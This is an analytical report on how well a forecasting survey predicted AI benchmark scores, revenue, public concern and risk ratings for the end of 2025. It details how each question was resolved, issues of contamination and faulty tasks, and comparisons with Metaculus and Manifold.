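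This seems unlikely to explain the whole change on FrontierMath. Ajeya Cotra entered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before the o3 announcement. They turned out to be too high on nearly every benchmark, but not on FrontierMath. She was not pessimistic about AI progress, so her forecasts suggest that early respondents went low on FrontierMath because they didn't yet know about o3, though this is only one case.

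The organisers also updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened, so late respondents saw higher starting scores whether or not they had followed the news. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of hearing about o3 from that of seeing higher starting scores. The update did not reach everyone, as some of the people who gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were still reasoning from a score of 55%.

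Some respondents cited o3's 72% as the existing record on SWE-bench Verified, although that score did not count. A late respondent who predicted 88% may have expected a gain of 16 points, when the prediction was actually 26 points above the best qualifying score.

Some people may also have changed their answers. The LessWrong appeal includes "my most recent forecasts", which suggests that respondents could return and revise. The best way to measure o3's effect would be to compare forecasts that the same people made before and after 20 December.

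The overall FrontierMath median of 40% in the table combines respondents who had not heard of o3, whose median was about 11%, with those who had, whose median was about 51%. If OpenAI had announced o3 after the survey closed, and later respondents had answered like the earlier ones, the published median would have been about 11%.

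## How scores rose during 2025 and how the questions were settled

The organisers compared the forecasts with actual scores twice. Binksmith and colleagues published a progress report on 8 May 2025, and AI Digest announced the resolutions in January 2026. Both times they relied on results that others had published. For four of the five benchmarks, the final score came from a company that had built the winning system or part of it. Epoch AI measured the final score on the fifth, FrontierMath.

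The published results often didn't quite fit the questions. Companies left out tasks, allowed different numbers of attempts or used a revised version of the benchmark, and the organisers had to accept the nearest available result. Some of the final scores are therefore approximate, even though they are given with decimal places.

### RE-Bench

Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at the end of 2024 with a score of 0.61, based on the best of 128 half-hour tries on each task. By May 2025, METR had found that OpenAI's o4-mini could beat the median engineer when it had 32 hours in total for each task. Binksmith and colleagues had no exact score for o4-mini, so they estimated it from METR's graph, which covered five of the seven tasks.

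Gemini 3 Pro achieved the final score of 1.13. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes the method. Google ran the model 24 times on each task, with a limit of two hours per run. It estimated the best score from 16 runs by repeatedly drawing 16 of the 24 at random and taking the highest score in each draw. For the Scaling Law Experiment task, Google used the average score instead, because the model cannot see its scores on that task and so could not pick its best run.

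Sixteen two-hour runs add up to 32 hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 128 tries could take 64. The score therefore rose from 0.61 to 1.13 with half the total time allowed.

A more serious problem is that Google left out two tasks because they require internet access. One is to fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions, and the other is to build a scaffold for programming-contest problems in the language Rust. The survey had asked about "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks". An average of 1.13 over five tasks means a total of 5.65. If Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 0.8 on the missing two, its score over all seven would have been:

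(5.65 + 2 × 0.8) / 7 = 1.04

If it had averaged 1.5 on the two missing tasks, the score would have been 1.24. The median forecast was 1.1, so respondents could have guessed slightly too high or slightly too low, depending on the results of those tasks.

Google presented its results in a chart and gave no average in the text, so the organisers presumably calculated the 1.13 from the chart. The average also depends heavily on two tasks, Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 models. It scored about the same as they did on the other three.

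Nobody evaluated some of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI thinks one of them might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro. Leaving out models could only have lowered the recorded maximum, whereas the missing tasks could have raised or lowered the score.

A score of 1.13 is better than the engineer's reference solution and above the median engineer's 0.66, but below the 1.27 that METR got by taking the best of eight engineers' eight-hour runs, at an estimated cost of $10,000. Google considered the result "substantially below" the level at which it would worry that AI could automate its research.

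### SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose in fairly small steps. The best qualifying score was 55% when the survey opened, 62% by the end of December 2024 and 70% in May 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the mid-year record at 74.5%, set by Claude Opus 4.1, and calls progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow".

The final score, 80.9%, appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November. Anthropic also lists 77.2% for its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Without Opus 4.5, the highest score in that comparison would have been 77.9%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

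How fast the record rose depends on whether one counts the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024. The organisers rejected that score as pass@5, and five attempts can make a big difference. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of fixing a particular bug on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

The system would probably get credit for this bug under pass@5, although a single patch would probably fail.

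The record rose by 19 points in 2025 when measured from the best qualifying score at the end of 2024, but by only 9 points when measured from o3's 71.7%. In May, the record under the survey's rules was still lower than the score OpenAI had announced for o3 five months earlier. Epoch AI's table of results gives 71.7% as the starting score after o3, which makes progress in 2025 look slower than it was under the survey's rules.

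The score for Opus 4.5 clearly met the pass@1 requirement. Anthropic ran the benchmark five times and reported the average, which was between 404 and 405 issues resolved per run. Extended thinking, a mode in which the model deliberates before it answers, was off for these runs. With it on, the score was 80.6%, a difference of one or two issues, which is too small to show much about whether deliberation helps.

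It is harder to know whether the model had seen some of the problems before. Anthropic says it filters out training documents that contain several exact question-and-answer matches, share long passages with a test, or include special marker text that some test designers insert. But on one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's working ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671. The model instead wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic then found rephrased AIME questions and solutions that the filters had left in the training data.

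That example concerns a different benchmark and doesn't show that memory raised the SWE-bench Verified score. The organisers did not adjust for contamination, since the resolution is exactly Anthropic's published figure. OpenAI published its finding that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training only after the ruling.

### Cybench

The Cybench record rose 47 points, from the 35% that respondents saw on the survey page to the final 82%. The rise was 37 points if measured from the 45% that the US AI Safety Institute had already found for o1.

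In May, Binksmith and colleagues knew of no published Cybench score for o3, but there were strong signs that 45% was out of date. On a separate set of professional-level security challenges that OpenAI used internally, o1 had scored 23%, o3 58%, and Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, 70%. The organisers expected both newer systems to beat o1 on Cybench "by a considerable margin".

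Much of the later rise in Cybench scores came with two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of the tasks on a single attempt, which Anthropic described as a striking improvement over Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 then reached 82% in November. Both scores come from Anthropic's safety tests, where the company uses Cybench to check how much its models could help attackers.

Anthropic did not run one of the 40 tasks, citing technical problems and lack of time. Ajeya Cotra, reviewing her own forecasts, describes the result as 32 correct out of 39. The original figure is an average success rate, so the model may have solved some tasks only part of the time. Including the missing task would have made little difference, since the score would have been 80% if the model had always failed it and 82.5% if it had always solved it.

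The number of attempts probably matters more. The survey allowed up to ten graded attempts per task on Cybench, but the 82% is a pass@1 score. A pass@10 score for the same model would also have counted and could not have been lower, so the resolution is conservative. The respondents' median forecast was 62%, and a higher score would have put it even further off.

Anthropic later gave Opus 4.5 a score of 89% on a subset of 35 of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected. That is about 31 solved tasks, compared with 32 of 39 before. Leaving out four tasks, most of which the model had been failing, would be enough to explain the higher percentage, so it need not mean that the original test had missed some of the model's ability.

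### OSWorld

The organisers had the most trouble with OSWorld, where they changed the resolution after Epoch AI had written its analysis.

The record was 24.5% at the start. In May Binksmith and colleagues said the record had risen about halfway to the median forecast of 60%, which would put it at about 42%. A new version of Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a web browser, scored close to that, at 42.9%. According to a comment on Manifold, OpenAI thought faulty automatic grading had made this score too low. In August a system called CoAct-1 reportedly scored 60.76%, already above the median forecast.

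By then the benchmark had changed. The July revision, known as OSWorld-Verified, affected most of the tasks, and Epoch AI adds that the maintainers have since updated about 10% of the task instructions. A trader on Manifold found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored between 26% and 28% on the original, got about 36% on the revised version, while OpenAI's computer-using agent fell from 36% to about 31%. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions, no simple correction can convert new scores into old ones.

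Another trader, JoshYou, argued that scores on the revised version should not count. Eli Lifland agreed that the organisers should use the original "as best we can estimate". He planned to ask the benchmark's creators for help, and otherwise to make his own estimate or cancel the question. But hardly anyone had a reason to keep testing new systems on the original tasks.

The labels in published results do not help much in identifying the version of the tasks, because a company could evidently write one name and mean the other. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every mention of "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified". Both scores that the organisers used to settle the question date from after July, so they were probably measured on the revised tasks.

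The first of these was 66.3%, again from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic averaged five runs in which the model had one attempt at each task and up to 100 steps to complete it. The organisers later replaced this score with 72.6%, which Simular (2025), a developer of computer-using agents, had announced on 16 December.

Simular's scaffold, Agent S3, gets the higher score by doing each task ten times. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPT-5 controls the computer in five of the runs and Opus 4.5 in the other five. For each run, Opus 4.5 then compares the screenshots from before and after each action and notes what changed. GPT-5 reads the notes from all ten runs together and chooses the run that seems to have done the task best. OSWorld's script grades only that run.

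Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with a single run. Choosing among ten GPT-5 runs raised this to 69.9%, a result Simular had published on 2 October, and mixing the two models raised it to 72.6%. If choosing among ten runs was acceptable, 66.3% was already below the record when Anthropic published it.

Whether Simular's method was acceptable is debatable. The survey ruled out pass@k on OSWorld because the students had made one attempt without seeing the grading. One Manifold trader thought the method complied because its runs share a plan and branch off partway through, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe ten complete, separate runs. A better defence is that GPT-5 chooses among the runs without access to the grading script and submits one answer. However, the students couldn't do a task ten times and keep the version that looked best. If they could have, they would probably have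 scored above 72.4%.

Cost is another problem. At the illustrative wage of $30 an hour, the survey's limit was about $1 per OSWorld task. One run of Agent S3 with GPT-5 makes about 35 model calls, so ten runs make about 350. To stay under $1, each call would have to cost less than 0.3 cents, not counting the judging. That would be difficult with calls that include screenshots, although a higher assumed wage would raise the limit.

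Changing the resolution from 66.3% to 72.6% doubled the error of the median OSWorld forecast. The forecast was 60%, so its error grew from 6.3 points to 12.6. It had been more accurate than the SWE-bench Verified forecast, which missed by 7.1 points, but the second ruling made it less accurate. The change also decided who won on Manifold, where traders had bet on ten-point ranges and the market paid out on 70% to 80%.

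The new score also put AI just ahead of the students, whose exact result was 72.36%. Simular announced that its agent had outperformed humans, but the lead amounted to less than one task. The company had also tested Agent S3 on only 361 of the 369 tasks the students did. If the agent had failed the other eight, its score would have been about 71%.

### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath record was 2% when the survey opened and 24% after o3. Binksmith and colleagues reported nothing higher in May. The final score, from Epoch AI's own tests, was 40.7%. In its discussion of the result, Epoch AI does not name the system that achieved it.

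The starting score of 24% was based on OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI, which got only 18.7% for o3. The record rose by 22 points during 2025 if both scores are taken from Epoch AI's tests, but by less than 17 if OpenAI's figure is the starting point.

Epoch AI says that its results are often somewhat lower than OpenAI's. For o3 the gap was about five points, and with the same gap at the end of the year, a developer's score would have been about 46%. The median forecast of 40% was within a point of the resolution, so the choice of evaluator could have changed the result by more than the forecast's error. Respondents who took 24% as their baseline could not have known that the final score would come from a stricter test.

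Epoch AI also added a harder fourth tier of problems in the summer of 2025, but Cotra points out that the survey question covers only the original three, now called Tiers 1–3. The organisers therefore had a stable definition for this question, which they lacked for OSWorld.

Informal arguments could have raised the score, because a system can sometimes use one to reach the right answer without the full mathematics the problem is supposed to require, and the automatic check still gives it full credit. But systems had apparently lost marks for correct work because of errors that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, so the best system of 2025 would probably have scored above 40.7% on the corrected problems.

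### The scores together

The four final scores with a named system all date from the last two months of 2025. Respondents were therefore forecasting the scores of models that would not be released for most of a year. In the table, the May score for OSWorld is an estimate based on the organisers' description, and the May score for Cybench is the best result the organisers knew of.

| Benchmark | Start | May 2025 | Final | System behind the final score |
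|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | Above the median engineer, on five tasks | 1.13 | Gemini 3 Pro, on five of seven tasks (November) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 70% | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 (November) |
| Cybench | 35% (actually 45%) | 45% | 82% | Claude Opus 4.5, on 39 of 40 tasks (November) |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | About 42% | 72.6% (first 66.3%) | Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (December) |
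| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 24% | 40.7% | Not named; tested by Epoch AI |

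## How accurate the median forecasts were

The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the questions, described the medians as "about right on benchmarks", though the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low.

### The size of the errors

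The table shows each error in three ways, with the scores respondents saw when the survey opened as the baseline. A minus sign means the median forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error | Predicted gain ÷ actual gain | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 0.94 | n/a |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points | 1.27 | +0.55 |
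| Cybench | 62% | 82% | −20 points | 0.57 | −1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points | 0.74 | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points | 0.98 | −0.03 |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts were off by an average of about 10 percentage points. On Cybench, the median respondent expected the best system to solve about 25 of the 40 tasks, and the actual score was equivalent to solving about 33. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was off by the equivalent of 35 or 36 of the 500 issues.

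A seven-point error is more serious if the score rose by 26 points during the year than if it rose by 48. Dividing the predicted gain by the actual gain takes this into account. For SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55%, the calculation is:

(88 − 55) / (80.9 − 55) = 33 / 25.9 = 1.27

A perfect forecast would get 1, and a forecast of no change would get 0. The median respondent overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified by 27%, and underestimated it by 26% on OSWorld and 43% on Cybench.

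These ratios depend on the starting score. For SWE-bench Verified, the ratio is 1.38 with a starting score of 62%, the best qualifying score at the end of December 2024, and 1.77 with the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3. For Cybench, using the 45% that the organisers had overlooked lowers the ratio to 0.46.

Both measures treat a rise from 50% to 55% like a rise from 90% to 95%, although the second one halves the number of failures. Log-odds avoid this. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The error on SWE-bench Verified is:

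ln(0.88 / 0.12) − ln(0.809 / 0.191) = 1.99 − 1.44 = 0.55

The median forecast implied 7.3 solved issues for every unsolved one, but the actual figure was 4.2, so the forecast odds were too high by a factor of 1.7. On OSWorld, the forecast odds were 1.5 and the actual odds were 2.65, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8. The two errors are about equal in log-odds, though the OSWorld error is almost twice as large in percentage points. The Cybench error is the largest on this measure too, with forecast odds too low by a factor of 2.8. RE-Bench has no figure because its scores are not proportions and can exceed 1.

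The SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld errors are nearly equal only under the second OSWorld ruling. Under the first ruling, 66.3%, the OSWorld error would fall to 0.27. The log-odds errors are also calculated as if a perfect score were possible. If no system could have scored above 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the 88% forecast was close to the maximum, and the error would be 1.6, well above the Cybench error.

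Four of the five medians were too low, but this is weak evidence that respondents underestimated progress in general. The errors on RE-Bench and FrontierMath are smaller than the uncertainty about the results, which leaves two clear underestimates and one clear overestimate.

The FrontierMath median was also accurate partly by luck. It combined low forecasts made before the o3 announcement with high ones made after it, and each group's own median was further from 40.7% than the combined median was.

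### Why some forecasts missed

Epoch AI looked for explanations in the reasons that a few dozen respondents wrote. These respondents may not be typical, and Epoch AI presents its explanation of the Cybench error as a guess.

Many forecasters thought that developers would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores, because a high score suggests that a model could help with real attacks and might bring unwelcome scrutiny. But developers also have a reason to publish if they want to show that they take such risks seriously, and Anthropic reported its Cybench scores as part of its safety testing. Reluctance would also have kept the record low only if nearly every leading developer withheld its high scores, since a single published score is enough to set the record.

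Other respondents did not extrapolate from past scores and wrote that Cybench was hard. Epoch AI found it unclear how they had turned this impression into a numerical forecast.

The outdated record of 35% on the survey page may also have contributed to the error. The median respondent predicted a gain of 27 points. The same gain from the true record of 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, and the same gain in log-odds would have given 71%. The outdated record could therefore explain about half of the 20-point error, if respondents reasoned from it rather than picking a plausible final score.

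Some respondents expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified because they thought coding tasks suited reasoning models particularly well. Others pointed out that developers were competing on this benchmark, that Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model, and that some people's job is to raise the score. Respondents also argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of an S-shaped curve. With the record apparently at 72%, this led to forecasts near 90%, where they expected the benchmark to saturate.

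Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it "slightly puzzling" that scores did not get closer to 90%. It suggests that models may have fallen short on some problems, or that the result was partly chance. It doesn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much.

The result is less puzzling if respondents started from o3's score of 72%, which did not qualify. Their forecast of 88% would then be a gain of about 16 points. Adding the same gain to the best qualifying score, 62%, gives 78%, or 83% if the gain is calculated in log-odds. The actual score, 80.9%, was between the two.

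This can't be the whole explanation, because some respondents were still reasoning from 55%, which should have lowered their forecasts. But starting scores that were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified would have pushed forecasts in the direction of their actual errors.

Respondents who doubted that language models could interpret images well underestimated progress on OSWorld. However, about half of the median forecast's 12.6-point error comes from the organisers' decision to accept Simular's score.

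FrontierMath is unusual because Epoch AI asks why the score was not higher. Its analyst wrote in May 2025 that the record would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and still thinks 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. Roughly a quarter of the problems are undergraduate level, half are graduate level and a quarter are research level. A system that could solve the undergraduate problems and most of the graduate ones would score close to 75%.

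These difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems AI systems could solve, partly because an informal argument is enough to solve some of the hard ones. The median forecast was far closer to the result than the analyst's, although the analyst knew the benchmark much better than most respondents did.

### Did faulty tasks limit the SWE-bench Verified score?

The SWE-bench Verified error may also have occurred because no model could have reached 88%. If about a fifth of the tasks were impossible, 80.9% would have been close to a perfect score, and the respondents' only mistake would have been to assume that all the tasks could be solved.

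In January 2026, Epoch AI doubted this. It had tested many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one of them. No single model achieved that score, but the result shows that passing the tests was possible for at least that many problems. Epoch AI also cited estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

To estimate that range, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, started with the 85 issues that none of the five best systems on the official leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. At the same rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by also applying the rate to issues that only one or two of the systems had solved.

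The standard for a valid task was deliberately strict. One task failed it because the issue mentioned a problem with negative hours, while the tests also checked negative minutes. A careful programmer might well have fixed both.

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, produced a much higher estimate. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model.

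The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. This name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails immediately.

Another 18.8% had tests for things the description left out. One SymPy task comes from a code change that fixed three problems, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that problem but failed because they had not fixed the other two.

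The two estimates differ partly because the reviewers applied different standards. Brand and Denain found faults in 35% of the tasks they examined, while OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of its 138. Brand and Denain's rate should have been higher, because none of five leading systems had solved any of their tasks, whereas o3 could solve some of OpenAI's part of the time. If all the tasks OpenAI found faulty were truly impossible, the highest achievable score would be near 84%.

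Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%. For a few months, these scores seemed to support the idea of a limit in the low eighties. Anthropic then reported 93.9% for its new model Claude Mythos Preview in April and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July, both averaged over five trials.

A score of 96.0% means that about 20 issues remained unsolved. Even if all 20 were among the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI considered faulty, Claude Opus 5 solved about 62 of the faulty tasks. Faulty tasks therefore did not cap scores at 80.9% or 84%.

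Models may have solved tasks whose tests required undisclosed details because they had become better at guessing what a project's maintainers would do. They may also have remembered the answers, since the projects and their fixes are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI describes a task from Django, a web framework, whose tests require a parameter called edit_only that the issue does not clearly call for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

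OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three other models had memorized. Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80.9% was the survey's final score, gave the file and method changed in one fix and reproduced a comment from the code word for word. Its score may therefore overstate how well it would have done on unfamiliar code, though the test doesn't show how many points came from memorization.

Anthropic tried to measure how much memorisation affected Mythos Preview's score. A Claude model compared each solution with the official one and estimated the probability that it had been memorised, giving less weight to similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed the problems with high estimates and recalculated the scores, using a range of cut-offs. At the main cut-off, which removed between 8% and 15% of the problems on each of three versions of SWE-bench, Mythos Preview's lead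 over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its full lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained.

Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and other results support this. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to reduce exposure to the solutions, Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% and Mythos Preview 77.8%. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and has since audited it for faulty tasks too.

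These results still don't show how high a system could score without any knowledge of the answers. Anthropic's check compares models with each other, and it may have removed many of the tasks that OpenAI considered faulty. Anthropic also noticed a pattern consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems that the check picked out.

The testing set-up can also make tasks look harder than they are. Models did significantly better on SWE-bench Verified after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, according to its page on the benchmark. Epoch AI's earlier figure of 87% therefore probably underestimated how many tasks the models of the time could solve. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still estimates its error rate at 5% to 10%.

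Faulty tasks probably slowed progress in 2025, because they made up a growing share of the unsolved problems. But the record passed 88% by April 2026, at most about four months after the forecast's target date, so the respondents were mainly wrong about the timing.

### How often the 80% intervals contained the result

Epoch AI calculated how many of the valid 80% intervals contained the result on each benchmark.

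| Benchmark | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

Across all five benchmarks, about 557 of the 684 intervals (81%) contained the result. This is very close to the 80% expected on average from perfect calibration.

The 684 intervals are weaker evidence of good calibration than 684 independent tests would be, because all the intervals for a benchmark depend on the same outcome. If all 130 people who gave an interval for Cybench had entered 40% to 80%, they would all have been right with a best score of 79% and all wrong with 82%. One more solved task could have changed the share of correct intervals from 100% to 0%, even though the forecasters' judgement was the same.

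Real respondents gave different intervals, which makes the shares less extreme, but an unexpectedly good model still makes many respondents wrong at once. There were only five outcomes, and Claude Opus 4.5 contributed to three. If Anthropic had released it in January 2026, several of the shares could have been quite different.

For the same reason, the 70.0% on Cybench does not show that respondents were overconfident, and the 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified does not show that they were too cautious. The survey's median forecast for Cybench was 62%, but the 70.0% shows that most people who gave an interval allowed for a score of at least 82%.

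The 85.8% figure for OSWorld may be out of date, because Epoch AI's discussion of the benchmark still uses the first ruling, 66.3%. If the figure is also based on that ruling, the share for the new result, 72.6%, is probably lower, because 72.6% is further from the median forecast. Only a minority of respondents gave intervals, and they may have thought harder about their uncertainty than the rest.

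### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

The median forecasts were less accurate for AI's effects outside benchmarks, with the largest error on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the organisers put the actual figure at $30.4 billion. Of the 111 valid forecast intervals, 57.7% contained the actual figure, a smaller share than for any of the benchmarks.

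Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave the three companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, but Binksmith and colleagues had taken $3.6 billion of this from a report on OpenAI in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the year-end total at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast about $17 billion, had heard the same year-end total from a friend who looked into it.

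The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the better starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, which is still $8.6 billion too low. Using that figure would therefore have removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8 times even from the higher figure.

Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for 2025, which would be lower for a growing company. Cotra misread the question this way, but she thinks she got her number by multiplying the survey's starting figure, in which case the mistake made no difference. Of the 33 explanations that Epoch AI read, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year. The rest were too vague to tell.

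According to the survey page, OpenAI expected $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, so its annualised revenue at the end of the year would have to be higher than that. A forecast of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined therefore left less than $4.4 billion for Anthropic and xAI.

The median forecast for public concern was instead too high. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the organisers settled on 0.625%, based on Gallup's monthly polls. The figure depends on which months one averages, and Cotra gives 1% for December 2025 alone, but the forecast was at least double either number. A few people predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose a small round number.

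The four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings asked for probabilities. By May 2025, OpenAI had raised two of the ratings, those for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%) and model autonomy (65%). OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories in April, so the question about it can't be resolved.

In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats unresolved, because OpenAI's new framework rated only biological and chemical risks, under different rules. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were then still below the "High" level, though the company had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. By January 2026 the organisers had resolved the question as a yes, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2 met the original standard.

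The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would judge a model to have reached the "High" level. Many argued that AI would struggle to develop truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach "High" by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon OpenAI would judge that its models could do this.

The organisers' change of mind makes a large difference to how good these forecasts look. On the cybersecurity and autonomy questions alone, the Brier score of the medians is 0.14, clearly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With the third question included, it is 0.26:

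(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

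## How other forecasts of the same scores compare

An average error of about 10 percentage points is hard to judge without knowing how other forecasters did. Several other forecasts of the same scores were made that winter, most by groups of fifteen people or fewer and one by a formula. Comparing them with the survey is fair only if they were made at about the same time, since the survey closed on 20 January 2025 and anyone forecasting in late November 2025 could look up the scores of Claude Opus 4.5.

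### Metaculus and Manifold in early 2025

Metaculus opened matching questions on 4 December 2024, a few days after the survey began, but few people answered them. Manifold's matching markets had just as little activity. Manifold also let people trade in "Sweepcash", which they could exchange for real money, until it shut down Sweepcash trading in early 2025. Prices in the Sweepcash markets stopped changing on 12 and 13 February, a little over three weeks after the survey closed.

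A Manifold market has a price for each range of scores, so it takes some arithmetic to get a median. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, traders gave a 43% chance to scores below 85% and a 29% chance to scores from 85% to 90%. The median is the point where the total reaches 50%:

85 + 5 × (50 − 43) / 29 = 86.2

This treats all scores within a range as equally likely. The table gives the number of people behind each forecast in brackets.

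| Benchmark | Result | Survey | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 1.1 (380) | 1.25 (12) | 1.26 (6) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88% (378) | 79.8% (5) | 86% (15) |
| Cybench | 82% | 62% (345) | 70.3% (8) | 81% (7) |
| OSWorld | 72.6% | 60% (352) | 70.8% (10) | 73% (9) |
| FrontierMath | 40.7% | 40% (353) | 65.7% (15) | 56% (14) |

The Metaculus forecasts are harder to date. Those for OSWorld and FrontierMath are from February 2025, and the one for Cybench is from sometime between December and February. The forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* is probably from December, and the one for RE-Bench is from after 17 February.

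On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, Manifold's medians missed by 5.5 points on average, Metaculus's by 9.9 and the survey's by 10.1. The survey was the most accurate of the three on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The order of Metaculus and the survey on average depends on a disputed ruling about OSWorld. If the organisers had kept their first ruling of 66.3%, the average misses would be 7.0 points for Manifold, 8.5 for the survey and 10.6 for Metaculus.

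Manifold's lead probably came more from general optimism than from insight into particular benchmarks. Manifold and Metaculus both had higher medians than the survey on every benchmark except SWE-bench Verified. This helped them a lot on Cybench and OSWorld, where the survey was too low, and hurt them on FrontierMath, where Metaculus was 25 points too high. A different mix of benchmarks could easily have reversed the ranking.

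There was also very little money behind Manifold's prices. The OSWorld market shows only about 64 units of Sweepcash, and a trader in the SWE-bench Verified market complained that "you can only bet pennies". In markets this small, how the site divides the scores into answers can affect the forecast as much as trading does. The Cybench market had six answers, three of them at or below 72.5%. If all six had started with equal prices, the median would have been between 72.5% and 75% before anyone traded, much closer to the result than the survey's 62%.

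The extra three weeks did little to help Manifold's traders forecast the SWE-bench Verified score. One pointed out that the record had risen only a couple of points in early January and then not at all for over 30 days. Another thought 75% was within reach without a new model, and that the final score would depend mostly on how many tasks were faulty.

For FrontierMath, everyone who forecast in February had heard about o3 and about the 32% that OpenAI reported for o3-mini on 31 January, but many of the survey's respondents had heard about neither. The fairest comparison is therefore with the respondents who answered after the o3 announcement, whose median was about 51%. The larger crowd did better here. It overestimated the score by about 10 points, compared with 15 for Manifold and 25 for Metaculus.

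The later respondents' medians on the other benchmarks are unknown. If they were all higher than the published medians, they would be more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

### Why forecasts from late 2025 don't count

The last available Metaculus forecasts were 81.8% for SWE-bench Verified, 82.6% for Cybench and 42.4% for FrontierMath, all within two points of the results. As with the Metaculus questions about the end of 2024, this accuracy mostly reflects scores that developers had already published.

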